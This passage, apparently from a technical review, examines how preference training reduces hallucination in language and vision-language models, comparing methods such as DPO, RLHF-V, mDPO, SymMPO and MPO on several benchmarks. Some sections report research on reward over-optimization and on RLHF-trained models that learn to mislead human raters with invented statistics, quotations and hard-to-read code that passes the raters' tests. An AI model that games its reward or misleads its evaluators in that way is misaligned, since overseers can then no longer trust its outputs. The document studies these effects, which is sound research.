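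Their tests measured reasoning, not hallucination, and the reward model scored each answer without retrieving any documents. A judge that compares claims with retrieved documents can catch errors on subjects its training didn't cover, so it may stay useful for longer as the policy grows. The gain also doesn't always shrink with size. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that selecting better training prompts clearly improved a large model as well, even though a small model was used to select them.

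A weak reward model can also do active harm. If training continues for long enough, the policy finds answers that score well without being better, and its true quality declines while its score keeps rising. This is reward over-optimization. Researchers usually study it with a stand-in for the truth, in which a strong "gold" model provides the judgements and a weaker proxy learns from them. A formula from this work relates the gold score $R$ to the distance $d$ that the policy has moved, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model:

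$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The score rises at first, peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and then falls. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and how much data it was trained on. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Training without a separate reward model therefore doesn't prevent the eventual decline. This is a reason for some caution about F-DPO's large margin, which removes the usual slowdown in updates on pairs the policy has already learned.

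Evidence conflicts on whether larger policies over-optimize sooner. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters under the same reward model. The larger one gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against a language-model judge that reasoned before giving its verdict. The 8B policy reached the highest peak but began to decline after about 130 training steps, compared with about 320 for the 4B policy. The two smallest peaked near the end of training.

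The two findings can both be right, because one measures distance in KL divergence and the other in training steps, and a larger policy might reach the same distance in fewer steps. A training length chosen on a small model could therefore be too long for a larger one, and the final checkpoint would then show a smaller gain than an earlier one. In the 2024 experiments on DPO, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, which can look like greater accuracy on benchmarks that favour short answers.

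More judgements raise the ceiling, but slowly. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence that training allows. Once $K$ is larger than $\log M$, moving the policy further brings nothing. Doubling the gain from that point would require raising $M$ to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The experiments behind this result used a 70B gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and they measured general preference, so they give no direct figure for hallucination. They do suggest that collecting more labels of the same kind would not compensate for a reward model that is too weak.

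### Human raters and convincing errors

The first kind of feedback that developers applied to very large models was human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, which came in sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. On tasks whose answers should use only information from the prompt, the InstructGPT models made something up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3, which they were built from. On TruthfulQA, the two larger versions improved on GPT-3 models of the same size, while the 1.3B version did slightly worse. This is an early hint that small models benefit less, but the training also included examples written by people, so the preferences alone may not explain the pattern.

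OpenAI's labellers made those judgements, and the accuracy of such figures depends on how well raters notice errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on preferences makes errors harder to notice. They trained a 7B Llama-2 model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and a 7B coding model to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models in separate runs, one trained on judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They rewarded the coding model when its code passed the two simplest tests, which imitates how their raters checked programs.

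The raters had three minutes to check each answer and ten to check each program, and did not know whether the output came from the model before or after training. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but the share of outputs that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. To measure how often raters missed errors, Wen and colleagues looked at questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

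| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that raters accepted: before / after | All judgements that were wrong: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% / 65.1% | 42.9% / 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% / 70.2% | 40.8% / 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% / 47.9% | 31.3% / 45.7% |

Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would be wrong half of the time. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more often than that. The trained model invented statistics and quotations that looked relevant and kept its arguments consistent, whereas the untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. Raters spent slightly more time on these programs than on the untrained model's, so carelessness does not explain the result.

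If raters accept more false answers after training, hallucination can appear to fall when it has not. Suppose a model gives 40 false answers in 100 both before and after training. Raters who accept 41% of the false answers would count about 24 errors before training, and raters who accept 65% would count 14 after. The measured hallucination rate would fall by about 40%.

The raters had only three minutes, which is too short to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens closely. People with more time or a search engine would catch more errors. All the models had 7 billion parameters, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect grows with size. It might, because a model that writes better arguments can also defend a wrong answer better, and the errors it still makes tend to be in subjects that fewer raters know.

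Wen and colleagues tried one remedy, probing, which trains a small classifier on a model's internal activations to detect wrong output. Probing had worked almost perfectly on models deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the models in this experiment. Wen and colleagues also list other possible remedies, including language models that help raters by criticizing an answer, breaking the task into parts, writing test cases or debating each other. Most work on these aids had not tested them against errors that a model had learned to make convincing.

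The clearest improvement came when Wen and colleagues changed the reward to depend on whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose, and the remaining errors misled raters far less often. Correctness is easy to check when a question has an answer key or a program has a full set of tests. For open questions, a developer needs outside evidence for each claim, and the people or judge models assessing it must understand subjects on which the larger model rarely makes mistakes.

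## From text to images: what the method has to change

On text questions, feedback reduces false answers mainly by improving a model's recall of stored facts or by teaching it to abstain. But the number of dogs in a photograph a user took this morning isn't in the training data, so the model has to count them in the image. Feedback therefore has to teach image models to use the image, and preference pairs don't do this automatically.

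### Missed details and guesses from the scene

A vision-language model can make mistakes because its encoder misses a detail or because its language model fills in what usually appears in such a scene. In *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization*, Sarker, Sultan and colleagues (2026) tested how much depends on the image features by adding noise to images or masking parts of them before giving them to LLaVA-1.6, an open-weight model. The stronger the disturbance, the more the features changed and the more often the model hallucinated. The researchers attribute part of hallucination to unstable features, but masking also removes evidence, which may account for some of the extra errors.

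Yu and colleagues measured how often models guess which objects are present from the type of scene. For photographs of living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and streets, they listed the ten most frequent objects in each. They then compared how often a model falsely reported those objects across all test photographs and in photographs of the matching scene. For LLaVA-1.5, the predecessor of LLaVA-1.6, the rate for living-room objects such as chairs and remote controls was 25.2% overall and 41.8% in living rooms. For GPT-4V, an early OpenAI image model, the corresponding rates were 8.2% and 19.4%.

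Training data can strengthen such habits. Yu and colleagues point out that web captions often mention things the image doesn't show, and that ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote much of the instruction data for image models from text annotations. Random cropping, a common way to vary training images, can also cut out an object that the caption still mentions. When Yu and colleagues trained with cropping, 59.6% of answers contained a hallucination, compared with 55.5% without it. However, fewer answers had errors about objects with cropping (18.5% compared with 21.9%), and the test had only 146 prompts.

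Text-only feedback leaves the encoder unchanged and gives the language model no practice in checking a plausible guess against a picture.

### Human comparisons, with captions for the reward model

LLaVA-RLHF (2023) stayed close to standard RLHF. According to Yu and colleagues, its developers trained a reward model on 10,000 human comparisons and then ran reinforcement learning on 72,000 examples, using a 13-billion-parameter language model. Their main change was to give the reward model text descriptions of each image. A reward model given only the image can miss the same details as the policy, and a caption lets it check claims about those details against text.

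Captions help only with what they mention, and each comparison still gives a single verdict on a whole answer. The measured benefit was small. Human raters found hallucinations in 65.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's answers on MMHal-Bench, compared with 70.8% for the original LLaVA. In *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) later used an automated judge and measured a hallucination rate of 66.7% for the 13B version of LLaVA-RLHF, compared with 59.4% for LLaVA-1.5-13B without preference training. The models differ in other training too, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the feedback.

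### Human corrections and a weighted loss

For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues used corrections instead of comparisons. They argue that two separately written answers differ in three ways: what people really prefer, such as truth; features that happen to go with it, such as certain words; and random variation in wording. Learning the incidental features misleads the model, and the random variation means it needs more data. A corrected copy changes only the false segments, so it differs from the original mainly in truth. This avoids the problem in Lin and colleagues' experiment, where a model trained with DPO could learn the style of the preferred source instead of its accuracy.

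Objects accounted for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20%, numbers for 17% and attributes such as colour for 10%, with actions and other errors making up the rest. The answers came from Muffin, an image model built on the 13-billion-parameter language model Vicuna, and Yu and colleagues trained it on the corrected pairs.

They also changed the DPO loss. Standard DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens in an answer, so a long answer with one corrected word contains much text that has nothing to do with the correction. RLHF-V replaces this sum with a weighted average:

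$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unchanged}}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})+\gamma\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{corrected}}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\Big].$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$, and $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus $\gamma$ times the number of corrected ones. Yu and colleagues set $\gamma=5$. If 10 tokens in an 80-token answer are corrected, they receive 42% of the weight, compared with 12.5% in an ordinary average. Dividing by $N$ keeps the length of an answer from affecting its score.

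The weighting made little difference. With standard DPO on the same corrections, 57.5% of answers contained a hallucination, compared with 55.5% with the weighted loss, which is a difference of three answers out of 146. Errors about objects were equally frequent with both losses. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from other parts of the training.

Yu and colleagues also trained their model on 2,200 human comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF and found that 200 corrections worked about as well, which they credit to the corrections' clearer labels. But the corrections were made to Muffin's own answers, while the comparisons probably contained another model's answers, so part of the advantage may come from on-policy data.

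### How much RLHF-V reduced hallucination

The gain from RLHF-V depends heavily on the test. The table gives the share of answers with at least one error of the stated kind. A program counted the errors on Object HalBench, and people counted them on the other tests. Yu and colleagues built MHumanEval from 50 Object HalBench prompts and all 96 MMHal-Bench prompts.

| Test and type of error | Muffin | RLHF-V | Relative reduction |
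|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, absent objects | 50.5% | 12.2% | 76% |
| MHumanEval, positions | 16.4% | 7.5% | 54% |
| MHumanEval, numbers | 26.0% | 14.4% | 45% |
| MHumanEval, objects | 33.6% | 21.9% | 35% |
| MHumanEval, all types | 74.7% | 55.5% | 26% |
| MMHal-Bench, all types | 68.8% | 52.1% | 24% |

The 34.8% reduction in hallucination rate given for RLHF-V in the paper's abstract covers only errors about objects. Across all types of error, the rate fell by about a quarter, and more than half of the answers still contained a hallucination.

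Object HalBench probably shows the largest gain because it counts only common objects in long descriptions. A model can improve on it by no longer mentioning likely objects, such as a person or a chair, that aren't in the image. MMHal-Bench also includes questions about counts, relations and false premises, and leaving out guesses is not enough to answer these correctly. When Liu and colleagues retested both models, the benchmarks differed even more. The hallucination rate fell by 84% on Object HalBench, from 53.0% to 8.5%, but by only 16% on MMHal-Bench, from 66.7% to 56.2%.

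Part of this gain came from ordinary supervised training on accurate answers, not from the corrections. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a large set of questions about images with short human answers. That step alone lowered the share of MHumanEval answers with any error from 74.7% to 65.1%, half of the total improvement. Adding the corrections lowered it to 55.5%, a relative reduction of 15%. The rate of invented objects did not improve with VQAv2 (33.6% before and 34.3% after), but the corrections cut it by 36%.

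RLHF-V also did well on the test of whether a model guesses objects from the scene. Its hallucination rate for objects typical of a scene rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points when the image showed that scene, compared with 5.0 for GPT-4V and 9.2 for LLaVA-1.5. Yu and colleagues conclude that the corrections taught the model where reasonable generalization ends. The relative increases support a weaker conclusion, that RLHF-V invented far fewer objects but the scene influenced its remaining errors about as strongly as it influenced LLaVA-1.5's. Across the four scenes, RLHF-V's average rate rose from 3.9% to 5.6% and LLaVA-1.5's rose from 21.8% to 31.0%, both increases of a little over 40%.

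### Reusing the corrections on another model

Yu and colleagues also applied their data and method to LLaVA. The number of hallucinated segments fell by 13.8%, but the share of answers with a hallucination fell by only 5.9%. For Muffin, that share fell by 26%, or by 15% without the contribution of VQAv2. If LLaVA's share was measured on MHumanEval, where it started at 80.8%, the drop means about seven fewer answers with a hallucination.

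This experiment tests whether the data transfers between models, because the rejected answers contained Muffin's mistakes and the preferred ones were edited versions of Muffin's text, making both off-policy for LLaVA. The gain was small, as one would expect if such pairs lose much of their value on another model. However, LLaVA also differed from Muffin in its encoder and earlier training, and nobody corrected LLaVA's own answers for comparison, so the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit was lost by using Muffin's data.

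In a second test, Sarker and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6-7B with standard DPO on 2,000 pairs borrowed from RLHF-V's data. This gave no consistent improvement. The hallucination rate barely changed on Object HalBench, from 14.1% to 14.0%, and rose on MMHal-Bench from 42.7% to 46.2%. On AMBER, a set of about 1,000 images with annotated objects, the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 48.6% to 41.4%, but the descriptions also mentioned fewer of the annotated objects, 57.1% instead of 61.0%.

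### DPO can ignore the image

Another possible reason for such weak results is that the model learns nothing from the images during DPO. In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny-3B, a small image model, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. On MMHal-Bench, where both versions were given the images, the one trained without them scored about the same or slightly better.

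A model can lower the DPO loss while ignoring the image, because the loss falls whenever preferred answers become more probable relative to rejected ones. If the preferred answers tend to be more cautious or more detailed, the model can learn to recognize them from the text alone. Wang and colleagues ran this control on one small model with a 96-question test, so it shows that models trained with DPO can ignore images, but not that they always do.

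Their solution, mDPO, adds comparisons in which the question $q$ and the preferred answer $y_w$ stay the same and only the image changes. The preferred image $m_w$ is the original, and the rejected image $m_l$ is a random crop covering less than a fifth of it. The added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_w,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m_w,q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_l,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m_l,q)}\right).$$

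If training has raised an answer's probability by the same amount whatever the image, the difference between the two terms is zero and the loss stays at $-\log\sigma(0)$, or about 0.69. To lower the loss, the model has to raise the answer's probability more for the full image than for the crop.

Another term, called an anchor, penalizes the model when the preferred answer is less probable than under the reference model. This counters DPO's tendency to lower the probability of both answers.

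| Model and training | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench | AMBER: hallucination / objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B, untrained | 43.0% | 58% | 64.9% / 75.6% |
| Bunny-3B, DPO | 44.3% | 56% | 58.9% / 74.1% |
| Bunny-3B, mDPO | 27.0% | 42% | 37.7% / 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, untrained | 54.7% | 57% | 34.7% / 51.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 49.0% | 65% | 34.5% / 55.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 35.7% | 54% | 24.5% / 52.4% |

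All hallucination rates in the table are shares of answers. Standard DPO had little effect on most tests and raised LLaVA's rate on MMHal-Bench. With mDPO, the rates on Object HalBench fell by 37% for Bunny and 35% for LLaVA. Bunny also mentioned fewer of the objects present in the images, so part of its gain came from saying less. LLaVA did not mention fewer of them, but its rate on MMHal-Bench fell by only 5%, or about three answers. When experts compared Bunny's answers on that test, they rated the mDPO answer as better or equally good in 89% of cases.

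### Normalizing terms that no longer cancel

Liu and colleagues object that mDPO's added loss does not follow from the derivation of DPO. With an image $m$, the reward that DPO assigns to an answer is

$$r(m,q,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid m,q)}+\beta\log Z(m,q).$$

Computing the normalizing term $Z(m,q)$ would require a sum over every possible answer, which is impractical. In standard DPO it cancels, because both answers in a pair belong to the same image and question. In mDPO's comparison the images differ, which leaves

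$$\beta\log Z(m_w,q)-\beta\log Z(m_l,q).$$

Wang and colleagues' loss omits this difference. The term $Z$ is large when the reference model tends to produce highly rewarded answers for an image. If such answers are rarer for a crop, the omitted difference is positive, and mDPO pushes the two probabilities further apart than the derivation requires. The omission then acts like the margin in F-DPO, but its size is unknown and varies between pairs. mDPO's objective therefore differs from the derived one, though it is not necessarily worse.

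Liu and colleagues' alternative, SymMPO, pairs each image with a similar one, obtains a good answer for each, and uses that answer as the rejected answer for the other image. Each comparison then involves a single image, so the normalizing terms cancel. The model also can't rank the answers from the text alone, because the correct ranking reverses when the image changes. SymMPO encourages the margin between the answers to be about the same for both images, and it keeps mDPO's anchor.

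Liu and colleagues compared the methods by training LLaVA-1.5 at two sizes on the same 21,400 images and prompts. In each cell, the first figure is for the 7-billion-parameter model and the second is for the 13-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Object HalBench, hallucination | MMHal-Bench, hallucination | HallusionBench, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 56.5% / 51.2% | 56.2% / 59.4% | 41.7% / 43.5% |
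| DPO | 12.9% / 15.4% | 49.0% / 45.8% | 40.2% / 39.5% |
| mDPO | 19.9% / 20.9% | 50.0% / 43.8% | 42.8% / 39.9% |
| SymMPO | 19.5% / 20.4% | 42.7% / 39.6% | 44.3% / 44.6% |

SymMPO did better than mDPO on all three tests, but on MMHal-Bench the differences amount to seven answers for the smaller model and four for the larger. SymMPO also adds new answers for the similar images, so the comparison doesn't show that the cancelled terms caused the improvement. The anchor appears to matter more on MMHal-Bench. Without it, the smaller model's hallucination rate was 59.4%, higher than before any training.

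Standard DPO beat both image-based methods on Object HalBench. Liu and colleagues suspect that the captions used to label the data missed fine details. This is only a partial explanation, because all three methods relied on data made from the same kind of captions. Standard DPO also lowered accuracy on HallusionBench, which includes edited images that contradict what a model may remember. These results are consistent with Wang and colleagues' account that a model can learn from text to leave doubtful objects out of its descriptions without becoming better at reading the image.

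The data seem to matter at least as much as the loss. Standard DPO reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination on Object HalBench by 10% in Wang and colleagues' experiment and by 77% in Liu and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues took their preference pairs from a collection of answers by 12 image models. Liu and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 write answers and another model rewrite them. They also used about twice as many pairs, so the source of the answers may not account for the whole gap.

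### Automated labels for images

Liu and colleagues used two models, rather than people, to produce their labels. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a larger vision-language model, wrote a detailed caption for each picture. DeepSeek-V3, which reads only text, compared LLaVA's answers with the caption. It then wrote a preferred answer from the claims that agreed with the caption and a rejected answer from those that conflicted with it. If the caption omits a visible object, a correct claim about that object can be treated as false.

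RLAIF-V (2024), which shares several developers with RLHF-V, instead uses an open-weight image model, LLaVA-NeXT, to check answers against the picture. Liu and colleagues describe the method as splitting each answer into claims, turning the claims into questions, and verifying them one by one. This resembles Tian and colleagues' method for text, with an image model in place of Wikipedia. The image model can check details that no caption mentions, but it may make the same visual mistakes as the model being trained.

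In Liu and colleagues' tests, RLAIF-V lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate from 56.5% to 9.9% on Object HalBench (an 82% reduction) and from 56.2% to 39.6% on MMHal-Bench (a 30% reduction). But the model's accuracy on HallusionBench fell from 41.7% to 36.8%. Automated feedback can therefore reduce hallucination in image descriptions as much as human corrections do, or more, but it can also make a model worse at answering questions where the picture conflicts with what the model learned in training.

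### Training on the model's own answers

RLAIF-V also collects new answers from the model during training, so its data are largely on-policy. OPA-DPO, by Yang and colleagues, makes corrected answers on-policy by first fine-tuning the model to produce them. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* reports results for both and adds a third method based on a classifier. All rows below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

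| Training | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench | AMBER: hallucination / objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 55.0% | 61% | 34.7% / 51.6% |
| mDPO | 35.7% | 54% | 24.5% / 52.4% |
| RLAIF-V | 14.7% | 38% | 16.2% / 50.4% |
| OPA-DPO | 14.0% | 45% | 11.4% / 45.5% |
| classifier, on-policy | 12.3% | 30% | 13.6% / 48.6% |

The three methods that train on the model's own answers have much lower hallucination rates than mDPO, whose pairs came from other models. But they also used different prompts, judges and amounts of data, so this table cannot show how much of the difference comes from training on the model's own answers. OPA-DPO reached the lowest rate on AMBER partly because the share of present objects it mentioned was about six percentage points lower. Its rate on Object HalBench is 14.0% here but 6.1% in Liu and colleagues' tests, which suggests that results can vary between research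 groups even on the same benchmark.

The classifier experiment includes a more direct comparison. In the first of two training rounds, the preferred answer was the reference answer from an existing dataset, and the rejected one was a hallucinated answer from the model. In the second, the model wrote five answers to each prompt, and a classifier built on Qwen2-VL-7B estimated how likely each was to contain a hallucination. The classifier also saw the correct answer, which made its task easier. The answer least likely to contain a hallucination became the preferred one if the classifier judged it free of hallucination, and the worst hallucinated answer became the rejected one. The procedure dropped prompts whose answers were all judged hallucinated or all judged free of hallucination.

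The experimenters then repeated the second round with the same rejected answers but took the preferred ones from the datasets again.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| untrained | 55.0% | 61% |
| after the first round | 48.7% | 50% |
| second round, preferred answers from datasets | 24.3% | 48% |
| second round, preferred answers from the model | 13.7% | 34% |

Training on the model's own answers worked clearly better on both tests, though off-policy answers still helped. Some of the difference may also come from style, as it may have in Lin and colleagues' experiment, because reference answers in datasets can differ from the model's answers in length and wording. A further change to the loss, giving more weight to pairs that the model distinguishes poorly, lowered the final rates to 12.3% and 30%.

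Using only good answers as the preferred ones also reduced hallucination. Without this filter, the training data almost doubled, but hallucination rates rose to 19.0% on Object HalBench and 65% on MMHal-Bench. In many of the added pairs, both answers contained hallucinations, so DPO made the less bad answer more probable, including its errors.

An example shows why the rejected answers should contain the model's own mistakes. Suppose a picture contains two dogs, and the model gives "three" a probability of 60%, "two" 30% and "four" 10%. If the rejected answer has "four", training lowers the score of that word. The probabilities have to add up to one, so the other words gain probability overall, and a gradient step raises the score of the most probable word the most. After one step of size 1 on the scores, the model's main error, "three", rises to 71%, while the correct answer, "two", falls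 to 26% and "four" falls to 3%. A preferred answer with "two" would counteract this, but the training would work better if the rejected answer had "three".

On-policy training also worked on LLaVA-1.5-13B, where the classifier method lowered hallucination from 52.0% to 11.3% on Object HalBench and from 52% to 25% on MMHal-Bench. The reductions for the 7B model were similar, but both models belong to the same generation and started with similar error rates.

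### Newer base models

More recent models start from much lower hallucination rates on some tests. In Sarker and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-VL-8B, an image model from Alibaba, hallucinated in 11.1% of its descriptions on Object HalBench before any further training, about the rate LLaVA-1.5 reached with the best feedback methods. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate on MMHal-Bench was still 38.5%.

Sarker and colleagues' method, INFUSE, uses human corrections from RLHF-V but replaces DPO with training on the model's internal representations. It has two stages:

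1. The image features move towards the average of 100 partly masked copies of the same image, so that small changes to the picture affect them less. The representation of the model's answer moves towards the corrected answer and away from the hallucinated ones.
2. The representation of each image moves towards that of its own corrected answer and away from the answers for other images. The model also learns to write the corrected answers through supervised fine-tuning.

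After training on 2,000 examples, Qwen3-VL-8B's hallucination rate fell by 63% on Object HalBench (from 11.1% to 4.1%), 61% on MMHal-Bench (from 38.5% to 15.1%), and 51% on AMBER (from 26.5% to 13.0%). The model also mentioned 67.4% of the objects in AMBER's images, up from 62.3%, so the improvement did not come from saying less. Its accuracy on HallusionBench rose from 68.0% to 72.1%.

Some of the reported figures should be treated with caution, and the Qwen3-VL results need independent confirmation. MMHal-Bench's eight categories are the same size, so the overall score should equal the average of the category scores. For the trained Qwen3-VL, the category scores average 3.64, but the reported overall score is 3.82. For LLaVA-1.5 the gap is larger, 3.10 against 3.78. Sarker and colleagues also say they did their own measurements of LLaVA-1.5-7B before training, but its rates on Object HalBench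 and AMBER match those that Wang and colleagues list for the 13B version.

These results are also weak evidence about preference training itself, because Sarker and colleagues report no DPO run on Qwen3-VL and no run with supervised fine-tuning on the corrections alone. The comparison on LLaVA-1.6 is more useful. Standard DPO left the hallucination rate on Object HalBench at 14.0%, but CHiP, a version of DPO that also compares images, lowered it to 5.8% with the same data. CHiP also reduced hallucination on AMBER from 48.6% to 25.7%, although the share of objects mentioned fell from 61.0% to 55.4%. Borrowed corrections can therefore still be useful on a newer model if the loss makes the model rely more on the image.

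### Models that reason before answering

Some image models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives them more chances to say things the image doesn't support. Qian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring*, found that such models pay less attention to the image while reasoning than when they answer directly. Attention is the weight the network gives to the image tokens when it produces the next word. More than 70% of the errors in their sample came right after words such as "however" or "therefore", where the model was especially uncertain how to continue. The link between the drop in attention and errors was strongest in the network's middle layers.

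In one set of 63 cases, the model reconsidered its work unprompted in only four. Asking it to do so rarely helped, and it corrected itself in eight of 72 cases. It often produced a phrase such as "let me check" without renewed attention to the image.

The V-STAR training method applies GRPO to Qwen2.5-VL-7B with three automated rewards and no human judgements. The first reward depends on whether the final answer matches the reference. The second is higher when the model's middle layers attend more to the image at points of high uncertainty. The third encourages the model to pause after such a point and re-examine the image. To teach this, V-STAR sometimes inserts an instruction to reconsider, then removes it from the text used for training. V-STAR also trains the model to imitate reasoning that ended in a correct answer.

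| Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with | MMHal-Bench score (0 to 6) |
|---|---|
| no further training | 3.50 |
| reward for the final answer | 3.81 |
| the same, plus reward for attention | 3.92 |
| the same, plus reflection instead of attention | 3.99 |
| all three | 4.12 |

The reward for correct answers alone produced half of the improvement. The attention reward by itself added 0.11 points, which is a small gain on a test of 96 questions. V-STAR also raised accuracy on the adversarial version of POPE from 83.1% to 87.6%, but on HallusionBench only from 60.3% to 62.3%. Other reasoning models of similar size scored between 3.00 and 4.06 on MMHal-Bench. Some scored above the untrained Qwen model and some below it, so training a model to reason doesn't consistently reduce hallucination.

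Rewarding attention is also risky because a model could learn to attend more to the image without using what it finds there. Checking the final answer does not fully prevent this, because a correct answer gets the same reward even if the reasoning describes an object that isn't in the picture.

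## Larger image models, video and sound

The image models in the preference experiments so far had about 3 to 13 billion parameters. A group around Shanghai AI Laboratory trained much larger ones with Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO), a recipe it developed in 2024. The group applied MPO first to two sizes of InternVL2, an open-weight image model, and then to seven sizes of its successor, InternVL2.5, from 1 to 78 billion parameters. The main goal was better reasoning about images, but part of the training data targets hallucination directly.

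### Finishing a description without the image

InternVL (2024) describes about three million preference pairs in its release notes for the seven models, most of them about reasoning. When a question has a known answer, the model writes out its reasoning and a final answer. The preferred responses are those that reach the known answer, and the rejected ones reach a different answer or no clear answer.

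Open requests, such as "describe this picture", have no answer key. For these, InternVL2-8B writes a description while given the image, which becomes the preferred answer. A program then cuts the description in half, and the same model finishes it without the image. The new ending serves as the rejected answer. If the first half mentions a table laid for dinner, the new ending may add a fork and a wine glass, because those words usually follow. The rejected text therefore contains the kind of guess a language model makes when it ignores the picture, and the method needs no human labels.

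The same model writes both endings, so they should differ less in style than a person's answer and a model's answer would. If both answers keep the shared first half, its tokens have the same probabilities in each and cancel in the DPO loss, so only the endings affect the loss.

The labels are noisy, though. InternVL acknowledges that the preferred descriptions can contain errors, but argues that endings written without the image contain more. That is plausible on average but doesn't hold for every pair. Suppose 30% of the endings written with the image contain an error and 70% of those written without it do, independently of each other. Then the label prefers a correct ending to one with an error in 49% of pairs, and does the reverse in 9%. In the other 42%, both endings are correct or both contain an error.

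### A loss with three parts

MPO adds two terms to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=w_p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+w_q\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{quality}}+w_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{generation}} .$$

The weights $w$ set how much each term counts. The generation loss is the ordinary supervised one, which raises the probability of the preferred answer. The quality loss looks at each answer separately. With $r=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward that DPO assigns to an answer, it is

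$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{quality}}=-\log\sigma(r_w-\delta)-\log\sigma(\delta-r_l),$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the preferred and the rejected answer. The loss falls when the preferred answer's reward is above $\delta$ and the rejected one's is below it. The value of $\delta$ is a moving average of recent rewards.

These additions address a weakness of DPO, whose loss can fall while both answers become less probable. Suppose the preferred answer's reward drops from 0 to −1 and the rejected one's from 0 to −3. The margin grows to 2, so the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13. With $\delta$ fixed at zero, the quality loss would be 1.36, mostly because the preferred answer has become less probable. But if rewards have dropped everywhere and $\delta$ has followed them to −2, the quality loss is only 0.63. The moving average thus largely removes the penalty for a general decline, so the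 generation loss has to prevent one, as the anchor does in mDPO.

### Two sizes of InternVL2

MPO raised InternVL2-8B's average score on MMHal-Bench, where the judge rates answers from 0 to 6, from about 3.3 to 3.5. It raised the 76-billion-parameter version's score from 3.8 to 4.2, which the developers presented as evidence that the method scales.

The evidence is thin, because the benchmark has only 96 questions and the scores have no confidence intervals. As a rough guide, if ratings of single answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, and a model's ratings on the same question before and after training have a correlation of 0.5, the average change has a standard error of about 0.2. By that estimate, the smaller model's gain could easily be chance, while the larger model's gain is about as large as chance would plausibly produce. The two gains differ by 0.2 points, with a standard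 error of about 0.3. MPO may well have helped at 76 billion parameters, but there is too little evidence to conclude that it helped more there than in the smaller model.

A higher average score doesn't necessarily mean fewer hallucinations either. Only ratings below 3 count as hallucinations, so the average also rises when an answer without hallucinations becomes more informative. A gain of 0.2 over 96 answers is about 19 rating points, which ten such answers could produce by improving two points each.

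The two models differ in their components as well as their size. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes InternVL2-8B as combining an image encoder of 0.3 billion parameters with a language model from the InternLM family. The 76B version has an encoder of 5.5 billion parameters and a language model built on Llama 3.

### Seven sizes of InternVL2.5

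The release notes for InternVL2.5 provide a better test because they give scores before and after MPO at every size. Only one of the eight benchmarks, HallusionBench, is about hallucination. The table shows its scores alongside the changes on MathVista, which tests mathematics with images, and MMMU, which asks college-level questions about images from many subjects.

| Parameters | HallusionBench: before / after | Change | Change on MathVista | Change on MMMU |
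|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 39.4 / 40.0 | +0.6 | +5.9 | −0.4 |
| 2B | 42.3 / 43.0 | +0.7 | +5.3 | +1.8 |
| 4B | 46.6 / 47.8 | +1.2 | +4.5 | −0.2 |
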